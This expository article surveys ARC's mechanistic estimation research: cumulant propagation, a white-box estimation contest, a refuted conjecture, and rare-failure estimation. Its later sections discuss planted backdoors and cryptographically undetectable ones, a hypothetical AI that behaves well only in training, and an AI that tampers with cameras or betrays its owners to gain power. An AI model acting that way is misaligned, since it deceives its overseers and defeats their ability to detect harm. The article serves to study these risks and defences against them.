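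Both problems shrink as networks get wider. At width 256 the correlation between two units is typically around 0.06, and at that correlation the shortcut for covariances is off by only about 2%. Each unit also adds up 256 terms instead of two, so by the central limit theorem its sum is close to normal. Higher-order cumulants can then correct most of the remaining error.

### A tie with sampling, then a win

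Wu and colleagues prove in their first theorem that cumulant propagation achieves a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²). Sampling takes the same time, up to a constant factor, because it runs the network 1/ε² times, and each run requires about n² multiplications per layer. They prove in their second theorem that a faster version takes only O(n/ε²) when ε² is O(1/n²), which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

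The tie arises because the algorithm can only track a whole number of orders. If it tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error is proportional to 1/n^K and its running time is proportional to n^(K+1). Sampling needs n^K runs to reach the same error, which takes time proportional to n^(K+2), so cumulant propagation is n times faster at this exact tolerance. But if we want an error slightly smaller than 1/n^(K−1), order K − 1 is not quite enough, and the algorithm must track order K. Sampling then needs only slightly more than n^(K−1) runs, which also takes time proportional to n^(K+1), so cumulant propagation is no longer faster.

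The faster version removes the extra factor of n by storing the highest-order cumulants more compactly. At width 256 there are about 17 million third-order entries. Wu and colleagues found that these have a factorised form whose size is proportional to n², and that every step of the calculation preserves this form. Tracking cumulants up to order K then takes time n^K instead of n^(K+1), for K of 3 or more. The method can't help with loose tolerances, because passing even the ordinary covariances through a layer takes time n³, which is within n/ε² only if ε² is at most about 1/n².

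Covariances between different units shrink as the network gets wider, so small errors in them do little harm to cumulant propagation, but the variance of a single unit doesn't shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate, more accurate calculation for quantities that involve the same unit more than once. When K is odd, they also track one extra number from the next order. Without these two changes, the error stopped falling as the width increased, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

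The theorems assume that the depth stays fixed while the width grows, and that the activation function is a polynomial. ReLU is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues expect the proofs to extend to it. The theorems also require that ε shrink no faster than some power of 1/n. The error is averaged over random weights, so it could be much larger for an unusual network.

The last condition matters because the principle requires G to match sampling at every tolerance. For a network of fixed width, we can get as close to the truth as we like by sampling more inputs. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can keep matching sampling as the tolerance shrinks, even when the weights are random.

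### Experiments at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and with 2 to 12 hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to order 4. They treated the average over about 17 billion random inputs as the true answer and measured compute by counting arithmetic operations.

With 4 hidden layers and width 256, their best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. They usually needed 10 to 100 times fewer operations to reach the same error, and sometimes over 100 times fewer. With 2 hidden layers, they needed around 1,000 times fewer. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a refinement of sampling that spreads its inputs evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

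The algorithms' advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper, and with 8 hidden layers, those that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly fit this. If the error grows at that rate, going from 4 hidden layers to 8 multiplies it by 16 when K is 4, whereas the error of sampling doesn't depend on depth. More width would restore the advantage. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) opened a contest to improve on these algorithms. The contest began with networks of 8 hidden layers and width 256.

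Counting operations also makes the method look somewhat faster than it is. On actual hardware, the algorithms often took longer than sampling, mostly because a small share of their operations ran as unoptimised code, though they were still faster with 2 hidden layers. The slowdown looks like a problem that engineering could solve.

Another experiment replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a unit's total exceeded 3, so that the average became the probability of an uncommon event. Cumulant propagation tracked third-order cumulants and used about as many operations as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than always answering zero when the probability is below about one in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million. Much of this accuracy came from the third-order cumulants. A method that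 sampled the mean and variance of the total and assumed it was normally distributed did clearly worse.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, adjusting its weights to reduce the estimated average difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random inputs. They suggest that sampling errors partly cancel out over many training steps, while cumulant propagation can make similar errors at each step.

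### Other random problems, and trained networks

ARC has similar results for several problems that have nothing to do with layers. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, cover three of them:

- Cut a sphere with many random planes through its centre, choose one side of each plane, and estimate what share of the sphere lies on the chosen side of all of them. This is also the probability that every unit in a one-layer ReLU network is active.
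- Estimate how many ways of assigning true and false satisfy a logical formula made of random clauses with three terms each.
- Estimate the permanent of a random grid of zeros and ones.

In each case the quantity is the average of a long product, with one factor for each plane, clause or row. The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the information likely to matter most for the remaining factors. Cumulant propagation follows the same pattern, with layers in place of factors.

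All these problems are random instances with no θ and no π, so they don't test the principle's most distinctive claim, that every network, whatever its weights, has a short explanation that is good enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares them to the base case of a proof by mathematical induction. Every network starts out random, so an estimator has to handle random networks first. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

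Cumulant propagation won't carry over unchanged to trained networks. In a random network the higher-order cumulants are small, so the algorithm can drop them. Training can make particular ones large, and π would have to specify which ones to track. One idea is for π to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw, which would amount to compressing the network. ARC doesn't think this works as it stands. For example, if a network began by applying a one-way function to its own weights, the structure that mattered might be in the function's output, and a compressed copy of the weights would not reveal it.

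By November 2025, ARC's furthest progress with trained weights was on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the second set of weights. A polynomial can approximate what such a network computes, and π has room for the coefficients. ARC believes that an explaining algorithm could learn them in parallel with training. G would then have to add up an infinite series built from these coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, G has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. ARC was still looking for a fast enough method for layers that are large but not enormous.

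## Two attempts to judge estimators by performance alone

Nobody has defined "mechanistic" precisely, but researchers can measure an estimator's error and computing time. If the estimators that performed best always turned out to be mechanistic, researchers could search for good performance and would not need a definition. ARC tested two versions of this idea in 2026. It ran a contest that ranked estimators by error and computing time, and it worked on a conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by a margin that grows with computing time.

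### Scoring by error and cost

The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used the same kind of random ReLU networks as ARC's work on cumulant propagation. A program receives the weights of one network and must estimate the average output of each unit in the last layer. The grader compares these estimates with averages from a very large random sample. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, gives the score for one network as

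score = mean squared error × max(0.5, C/B),

where C is the computation the program used, counted mainly in arithmetic operations, and B is the amount allowed. The final score is the average over many networks, and lower is better. The minimum factor, which was 0.5 at first and 0.1 by Phase 2, stops a very cheap but inaccurate program from winning.

Under this rule, ordinary sampling gets the same score at any budget above the minimum, because doubling the number of runs halves the squared error and doubles the computing time, leaving their product unchanged. A program that scores lower is therefore more accurate than sampling for the same computing time. This is the matching sampling principle's requirement on accuracy and time, but tested only on random networks and with no condition on the method.

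Contestants could use any method, including sampling. Hilton and colleagues wrote in announcing the contest that they strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. They also wanted to see how far contestants could get by using language models to improve a well-defined score step by step.

The networks changed from round to round. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks four times as deep as those in the warm-up.

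| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth divided by width | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

In every round, the budget was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, changed a great deal between rounds. This matters because Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of cumulant propagation has a bound proportional to (L/n)^K, where K is the highest cumulant order tracked.

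### Sampling wins on deep networks

Phase 1 did not turn out as ARC expected. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one team describes switching from a program that calculated means and covariances layer by layer to an improved sampler, which scored 23 times better.

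In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the participant jamesrahenry (2026) collected the measurements that other participants had published. The organizers have not confirmed these figures, and most of the higher-scoring teams published nothing. But several teams independently found that cumulant propagation gets much worse with depth.

*Monetizing the approach to the moment-propagation frontier* gives the most detailed figures. According to the census, it reports that ARC's third-order method had a 46-fold advantage at 4 layers but only a 1.3-fold advantage at 32. The census doesn't name the baseline, which was probably a simpler calculation that also got worse with depth. The method's error grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 as the depth doubled from 4 to 8, then to 16, then to 32. If the error were proportional to (L/n)³, each doubling would multiply it by 8, so the conjecture gives roughly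 the right overall growth but doesn't predict that the factor rises with each doubling.

Tracking more cumulants did not fix the method. Fourth-order propagation ran out of memory at 16 layers on a machine with about 60 gigabytes, and at 32 layers on one with twice as much.

jamesrahenry also compared a simple analytic estimator with plain sampling at equal cost, for five widths and seven depths. At width 64, sampling overtook the calculation before 24 layers. At width 1,024 it did so only at 48 layers or more. For the networks of Phase 1, the two were about equal. This comparison used small samples, only twice as many inputs as the network's width, and the contest's budget allowed far more. A larger sample would have favoured sampling, because the simple estimator does not improve with more computing time.

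### Evenly spread inputs

Many of the best published entries in Phase 1 used *quasi-Monte Carlo*, which replaces random inputs with evenly spread ones to avoid gaps and clusters. For example, the average of x² for x between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Estimating it from ten random values of x gives a typical error of about 0.09. Using the ten evenly spaced values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 gives 0.3325, an error of less than 0.001.

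Spreading points evenly is harder when each input has 256 numbers. Doubling the input to one of the contest's networks doubles its output, so a program can account for the length of the inputs exactly and only needs to average over directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) uses a fixed set of 66,048 directions, taken from 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, where each axis gives two opposite directions. Axes from different sets always cross at the same angle, about 86 degrees, so no two axes are close together.

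The program used the same directions for every network. Its mean squared error was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for random sampling. Because it also did less arithmetic, its score was less than a quarter of random sampling's. Other teams independently found the same set of directions. One participant proved, for an idealised model of very wide networks, that no other fixed set of that size with positive weights could do noticeably better.

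Of the new methods in the census that never ran the network, the strongest was Team Puffi's. It approximated fourth-order cumulants with little computation and reduced the error of third-order propagation by 77%, but its error was still about eight times that of quasi-Monte Carlo on the same networks.

Calculation was more useful as a correction to sampling. Suppose a program runs a batch of inputs and finds that some units in an early layer are active slightly more than they should be according to the calculated averages. The batch is a little unrepresentative, and the program can adjust its final estimates to compensate. *Monetizing the approach* made this correction at the sixth layer, where the calculation was still accurate, and reduced the error by a factor of 2.39 on networks not used for tuning. It estimated that the same correction just before the last layer would reduce the error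 by a factor of 110 if the calculated averages there were exact.

Team Puffi's best entry combined evenly spread directions with a correction of this kind, and its score was about a seventh of random sampling's. Part of its accuracy came from the network's structure and part from running the network many times, and the score doesn't show how much came from each.

### Cumulant propagation wins on wide networks

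For Phase 2 the organizers made the networks wider and shallower, which they said was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This was reasonable in a contest meant to improve those methods, but it makes success in Phase 2 weak evidence for ARC's original expectation, because the organizers chose the shape of the networks after seeing which methods had won.

The change had a large effect. In September, a participant called 504aldo published a program in *Everything we tried* that used third-order cumulant propagation and scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. 504aldo measured plain sampling at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 200 times worse. Even if quasi-Monte Carlo and corrections had helped as much as they did for Team Puffi in Phase 1, sampling would still have been about 30 times worse. The program ranked only around tenth on the public leaderboard.

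ARC's third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the allowed budget. Each ReLU layer in these networks makes the distribution less normal, and later layers carry these effects forward. 504aldo found a much more compact way to store the effects of older layers. With this and faster matrix multiplication, the algorithm needed only a quarter of the budget. 504aldo also approximated the fourth-order cumulants by multiplying the covariances by a single number for each layer, which roughly halved the error. Claude, an AI model, wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

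The participants' figures fit the conjecture about depth and width fairly well. Depth divided by width was eight times smaller in Phase 2 than in Phase 1, so for third-order methods (L/n)³ was 512 times smaller. The measurements in the census imply an error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for third-order propagation in Phase 1. 504aldo's first third-order version had an error of 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ in Phase 2, about 270 times smaller. The error of third-order propagation went from 18 times that of sampling at the full budget in Phase 1 to about one twenty-seventh of it in Phase 2.

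Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November, but neither phase's final results appear to have been public by early December. The leaderboard scores are therefore provisional, but they show that whether the best estimator uses sampling depends on the network's shape, even when all the weights are random.

### What a score leaves open

Some entries in Phase 1 may have exploited the scoring. Two at the top of the public leaderboard had errors too low for any published technique to explain, and they disappeared when the organizers recomputed the scores. Another participant disclosed that the software for tracking operations counted multiplications but not additions in one type of calculation, which roughly doubled the effective budget. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (2026), marius_binner pointed to an entry that used the same number of operations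 on every private test network but different numbers on the public ones. This could happen if its creator had fitted it to the public networks.

Organizers can correct faults like these. The rules call for a final ranking on networks that no contestant has seen, and Phase 2 prohibited any computation outside the counting software. But even a perfectly accurate score wouldn't show whether a program was mechanistic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore offered separate prizes, $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, and chose the winners at its discretion. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC is most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in those that rely heavily on sampling, fine-tuned constants or opaque code optimised by language models.

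It isn't always obvious which methods those are. Pepper (2026), a contestant, remarked in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* that "Quasi-Monte Carlo is running it many times" and built a program that never runs the given network. Pepper trained the program to update its statistics from layer to layer on about half a million other random networks, with sampled averages as the correct answers. It scored about three times worse than plain sampling. The program relies on the given network resembling the ones in its training data, though it uses no observations of that network's behaviour.

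504aldo's program raises a milder version of the same question, because its numbers for the fourth-order cumulants come from a fit to eight of the public networks. Read strictly, ARC's rule against assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour seems to exclude both programs, although neither samples the network it is estimating.

The contest also tested each method at essentially one budget. Sampling gets more accurate with every extra run, while a calculation that tracks a fixed number of cumulants stops improving. One participant in the census found that with 64 times the Phase 1 budget, the best mixture of sampling and their own calculation gave no weight to the calculation. In Phase 2, sampling would have needed about 56 times the budget to match the error of 504aldo's program. So a method can win the contest without satisfying the matching sampling principle, which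 applies to every tolerance.

### Adding up the errors at every budget

ARC's other attempt was a purely mathematical standard that covers all budgets at once. In December 2026 Hilton and colleagues reported on a conjecture that every computation with a random input has a mechanistic estimator whose *cumulative squared error* is finite. The cumulative squared error of sampling is infinite.

The natural reading of the term is a running total. If E₁ is an estimator's mean squared error with the computing time of one run, E₂ its error with the time of two runs, and so on, the cumulative squared error is

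E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + …

For sampling, the error after t runs is the variance of one run, σ², divided by t. The total is therefore

σ² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …).

The terms of this sum get smaller, but they add up to more than any finite number. The third and fourth terms together are more than 1/2, because each is at least 1/4. The next four are each at least 1/8, so they also add up to more than 1/2, as do the next eight, the next sixteen and so on. The sum grows very slowly, reaching about 14.4 after a million terms and 28.2 after a trillion.

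To make the total finite, an estimator needs an advantage over sampling that keeps growing. An estimator with a hundredth of sampling's error at every budget would have a hundredth of an infinite total, which is still infinite. An estimator whose error stops falling also fails, however small that error is, because it adds the same amount to the total at every budget. The advantage can grow slowly, for example in proportion to the square of the logarithm of t, and Hilton and colleagues describe the gain as a logarithmic speedup.

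The mechanistic estimator for the circuit with 1,024 random answers shows how this is possible. After it has checked t cases, its mean squared error is (1,024 − t)/(4 × 1,024²), which reaches zero once it has checked them all. These errors add up to about 1/8. The errors for sampling add up to about 1.9 after 1,024 runs, and their total never stops growing.

If the conjecture had been true, researchers might have been able to find mechanistic estimators without defining "mechanistic", by searching for any estimator with a finite cumulative squared error. This property is mathematically precise, which ARC particularly wanted because AI systems are much better at formal problems than informal ones.

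### Where the speedup exists

ARC's researchers found mechanistic estimators with this speedup for several problems, including three that Hilton and colleagues list.

One problem concerns random logical formulas, and the estimator for it uses the methods that Hilton and colleagues had developed for averages of random products.

Another concerns tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. The task is to estimate the result of combining several random tensors by multiplying their entries and summing over the dimensions they share. Multiplying two matrices is a simple case.

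The remaining problem is to estimate how the outputs of a series of linear layers vary together. These layers compute weighted sums with no ReLU between them. Multiplying the layers' matrices gives the exact answer, but for layers of width n this takes time proportional to n³ with the usual method, while running a single input takes time proportional to n². An estimator with less time than about n runs would take can therefore only approximate the answer. ARC's result for this problem holds even for the worst possible weights, not just for random ones. This makes it closer to the matching sampling principle, which covers every setting of the weights, although real networks are not linear.

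### The counterexample

ARC had worked on the conjecture for about six months and was about to release a paper when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, as part of a collaboration between the two organisations. ARC verified the counterexample in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It released the paper mostly unchanged, along with the counterexample.

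An AI-generated summary describes a computation with B layers. In each layer an input is in one of B states, and a random table determines its state in the next layer. Each group of inputs has its own tables, and the groups merge from layer to layer, so later tables apply to more inputs. The output depends only on which half of the states the input ends up in.

The obvious way to find the output is to follow the input through all B layers, one lookup after another. A shortcut is to work through many layers at the same time, storing stretches of path that start at each of them. The input's path soon meets a stored one, and the two are identical from there, so the program can skip to the end of the stored stretch. This takes about B^(4/5) rounds of lookups, or roughly 65,000 instead of a million when B is a million, and another part of the construction makes each round take little computation.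 Very rarely, the path doesn't meet a stored stretch in time and the program fails.

Hilton and colleagues have not written a full explanation of why the construction defeats the conjecture, but they understand it well enough to be confident that it is a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording.

It disproves a version of the conjecture that counts only how often an estimator looks up entries in random tables, while the main conjecture concerns computing time. Extending the disproof to the main conjecture may require assuming that certain computations are hard, as the results about secret-key functions do. Hilton and colleagues consider the main conjecture very likely false.

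The counterexample shows that an estimator sometimes cannot keep increasing its advantage over sampling. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling. The speedups for particular problems are also still valid, because the counterexample only refutes the conjecture as a claim about every computation.

### Beating sampling by sampling evenly

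Even if the conjecture had been true, it would not have captured what ARC means by "mechanistic". Hilton and colleagues point out that quasi-Monte Carlo often outperforms random sampling in the same way, although it is not mechanistic.

The average of x² illustrates the problem. With t evenly spaced values, the squared error is 1/(144t⁴), so the cumulative squared error is about 0.0075, less than the mean squared error of a single random value, which is about 0.089. Quasi-Monte Carlo therefore passes the test easily, but it uses the formula x² only to evaluate it at the chosen values. It then treats these values as representative of all the others, which ARC does not want an estimator to do.

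Sampling at evenly spaced points can even be less trustworthy than random sampling. The function cos(20πx) completes ten full waves between 0 and 1 and has an average of 0. The ten evenly spaced values from 0.05 to 0.95 all fall at the bottom of a wave, so the estimate is −1. Ten random values would typically give an error of about 0.22. Random sampling has a probabilistic guarantee of accuracy for every function with a known limit on its variance, whereas a fixed set of evenly spaced points works well only if the function doesn't happen to vary in step with their spacing.

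A search for estimators with finite cumulative squared error could therefore produce a better arrangement of sample points instead of insight into the network's structure. Something similar happened in Phase 1 of the contest, where several contestants looking for low scores found the same 66,048 directions.

Hilton and colleagues see the counterexample as a setback for finding a simple formal stand-in for the matching sampling principle. They also think it counts against the specific approach of building estimates by identifying independent contributions to an average. They call it only a small negative update on the principle itself and on the feasibility of ARC's research as a whole.

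That seems fair about whether the principle is true. The loss matters more for testing the principle, because its most distinctive condition still has no formal definition. Finite cumulative squared error remains a useful target in some cases, and ARC still sometimes gives it to AI systems searching for estimators, but a person has to judge whether the result is mechanistic.

Hilton and colleagues now think that putting about a person-year of work into the conjecture was a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time. They think they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of settling such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure to prepare for AI systems that are even better at solving technical problems.

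## Rare failures and planted backdoors: what average error does not measure

Suppose a network fails on one input in a billion. An estimator that always estimates the failure rate as zero has a squared error of (10⁻⁹)², or 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the rate by running the network on 1,000 random inputs gives a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁹/1,000, or 10⁻¹², which is a million times larger.

But the two methods almost always give the same answer. In 999,999 cases out of a million, none of the 1,000 inputs fails, so sampling also gives zero. Sampling does worse only because in the remaining case it finds a failure and estimates the rate at one in a thousand, which is far too high.

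For a failure with probability p, sampling is more accurate than an answer of zero only with more than about 1/p runs. The error clause of the matching sampling principle compares squared errors, so if p is 10⁻⁹, an answer of zero satisfies it at any budget up to a billion runs. Zero would also satisfy it if p were 10⁻²⁰. In a system that handles a billion requests a day, the first rate means one failure a day on average, and the second means one every 270 million years. Counting each failure as a huge loss doesn't change the comparison, because it multiplies both squared errors by the same factor.

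The principle also requires an estimator to do as well as any program that searches cleverly for failures. But if nobody has such a program, an estimator can meet the standard and still miss every rare failure.

### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) therefore used a different score. They estimated how often three small language models, with one, two and four layers, would choose a particular token as their next output. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies, and picked 256 tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so with plain sampling the chosen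 token would usually not have appeared even once.

If p is the true probability and q the estimate, their score, the Itakura–Saito loss, is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0. Only the ratio of p to q matters, so a tenfold error counts the same at one in 100,000 as at one in a billion. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, one ten times too low scores 6.7, and an estimate of zero scores infinity. Many methods often gave estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula that they fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

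Two of the methods used *importance sampling*. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the inputs that begin with a certain rare word, and on no others. If one input in a million begins with that word, a researcher can run 10,000 inputs that begin with it, see about 100 failures, and multiply 1% by one in a million to estimate an overall failure rate of one in 100 million. Wu and Hilton's methods search for such inputs automatically by calculating which tokens would make the target output more likely.

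Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, can work without finding any input that produces the target. It records the model's internal state just before the output for each sampled input, and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then applies the presumption of independence to the trained network by pairing every first part with every second part, as if they were independent. About 65,000 states give 4.3 billion pairs, and the method counts how many would produce the target.

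Importance sampling did best, and the decomposition came next. Wu and Hilton still saw promise in methods that don't search for inputs. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a particular output, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, called the paper a negative result for ARC's methods. That is fair, since the method closest to ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling on the problems the paper tested.

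The ranking also depends on the score. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, objected that Wu and Hilton's adjustment uses true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They proposed a loss that stays finite for an answer of zero. For a single estimate it is

∫ (t − p)/(t + s)^α dt, taken from t = p to t = q.

The small number s keeps the loss finite, and α determines how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. When s = 0, the loss is half the squared error at α = 0 and the Itakura–Saito loss at α = 2. At α = 1.5, guessing ten times too low gives about the same loss as guessing ten times too high.

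Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator that works in stages. It multiplies the chance of getting part of the way to the rare output by the chance of reaching the next stage from there, and so on. For example, nine stages with a one in ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion. With α at 1.5, this estimator beat all the earlier methods on two of the models and tied with the decomposition on the third. With α at 2, the decomposition beat it, because the decomposition tends to overestimate and the higher α penalizes overestimates less relative to underestimates. Ranking estimators of rare failures therefore requires first deciding how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm.

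Wu and colleagues tested methods for estimating the probability of uncommon outputs in wide random networks. They measured error as a share of the probability itself, so always answering zero has an error of 100%. Cumulant propagation beat every method they compared it with until the probability fell to roughly one in 50 million. This is the best evidence so far that reasoning from a network's structure can reveal rare events. But the weights were random, so the networks contained no planted backdoors.

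### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A *backdoor* is a change that makes a model misbehave on a secret trigger and behave normally otherwise. A model could also acquire this behaviour without an attacker. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They defined a game for a class of yes/no rules:

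1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a rule f from the class.
2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker chooses another rule from the class, f\*, which disagrees with f on x\* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability 1/2, and must decide which it is.

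The defender may read the whole rule and run it on other random inputs. A class is ε-*defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

Defence can be impossible even in very simple classes unless the trigger is random and the attacker chooses f before seeing it. Suppose each rule accepts exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger could choose an f that accepts it and an f\* that accepts some other input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would receive a rule that accepts one input, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess which of the two rules it was.

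The mushroom program shows how a defence can work. Suppose there are 20 properties, all 1,048,576 kinds of mushroom are equally common, and the program rejects everything. An attacker changes it to accept one kind, the trigger. The defender runs the program on 200,000 random mushrooms and learns a new conjunction from its answers. About 83% of the time, the sample doesn't contain the trigger, so the new conjunction rejects everything. Its answer on the trigger then differs from the program's, and the defender can raise the alarm. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes a mistake very unlikely.

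Christiano and colleagues proved that this approach is essentially the best possible if computing time is unlimited. For a class of VC dimension d, the highest achievable confidence is 1 minus a quantity proportional to dε, or 1/2 if that is larger. Defence therefore works when ε is much smaller than 1/d, but it can fail when ε is about 1/d. If a class shatters d inputs, changing the label of one of them gives another rule in the class, and the defender cannot tell which rule is the original.

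Rarer triggers are thus easier to defend against, although they are harder to find by sampling. The defender only needs to check whether the model's answer to the current input fits its answers to other inputs, not to find the trigger or estimate how common it is.

Any class that an efficient PAC learner can learn is also efficiently defendable if ε is small enough, because the defender can use that learner to make the copies. The converse is false, at least when programs may consult a shared table of random values. Christiano and colleagues constructed a class of random-looking rules that no efficient algorithm can learn. The class is still efficiently defendable because any two of its rules disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't make a small change.

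Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is easier than learning. A decision tree applies yes/no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf k tests deep receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them.

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf i questions deep in the original tree and j questions deep in the altered one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and these make up at least 2^−(i+j) of all inputs. If the trees disagree on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, i + j must be at least 60. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep. So i is almost certainly below 30, in which case j is above 30. The defender can follow the input down the tree once and raise the alarm if its leaf is 30 or more questions deep.

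Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the tree arrives at its answer. But checking each part of a computation separately is not always enough. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from "A and B" on only one input, yet on a random input, each possible combination of values reaches every step of the formula with probability at least 1/8. A defender who looked for unusual values at each step would therefore find nothing wrong.

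### Backdoors that no efficient defender can detect

For programs in general, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, under the cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions exist and that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This kind of obfuscation rewrites programs so that if two programs behave identically, no efficient observer can tell their rewritten versions apart.

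The attacker starts with a secret-key function and obfuscates it. To add the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" key, which works for every input except the trigger and doesn't help anyone predict the answer there. The attacker then writes in the wrong answer for the trigger and obfuscates the result.

A third program, with the punctured key and the right answer written in, shows why this works. It behaves exactly like the original, so after obfuscation no efficient defender can tell the two apart. It differs from the backdoored program only in its answer for the trigger. Without the full key, an efficient defender can't distinguish the right answer from a random bit, and so can't tell whether the program contains the right answer or the wrong one.

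A defender with unlimited time could still win, because the backdoor affects only one input. As with Eve and the secret key, the necessary information is available, but extracting it takes too long.

ARC's reply is to watch the network's training, which is the idea behind "train and explain". A defender who had the original key could compute the right answer for the trigger and compare it with the network's output. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction but could plausibly obfuscate a network in a looser sense.

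This seems the right reply for a company that examines its own models, but it doesn't help people who download finished weights from someone they don't trust. It also depends on an explaining algorithm that ARC hasn't found yet.

The game also differs from ARC's main concern, which is a model that learns to behave well only during training. Such a model need not misbehave on randomly chosen inputs. Defences that learn a fresh copy are also less reassuring here, because a similar learning process produced the deceptive behaviour. Christiano and colleagues therefore hoped for more mechanistic defences but had few examples.

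### Right answers for unusual reasons

Sometimes the output looks fine even though something has gone wrong. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an AI model predicts what cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. It might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, so average error can't distinguish them.

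ARC proposed explaining why the model's outputs look good on trusted examples, and then flagging any new output that looks good for a different reason. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a practical version in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, training detectors on models' internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from the training examples. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

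Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define "a different reason" suitably. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagined a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, unlike anything in the training examples, and an AI that defends the diamond with its own swarm. A detector strict enough to catch camera tampering might well flag this defense too, even though the diamond is safe. A looser definition can miss a real betrayal, because an AI that always does whatever will gain it power behaves well in training and later betrays its owners for the same reason.

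ARC proposed a way to tell tampering from harmless novelty. If we could remove half of an AI's actions, an honest defence might fail, but the cameras would still agree about whether the diamond was there. Half-finished tampering would leave some cameras showing the diamond and others showing an empty vault. Matolcsi thought this clever, but noted that it fails if the robber is also tampering, because an honest AI that protected only half the cameras would leave them disagreeing too.

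The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommended Matolcsi's posts in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, and later largely agreed with him about anomaly detection. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned the hope for anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

### Inputs from an unknown source

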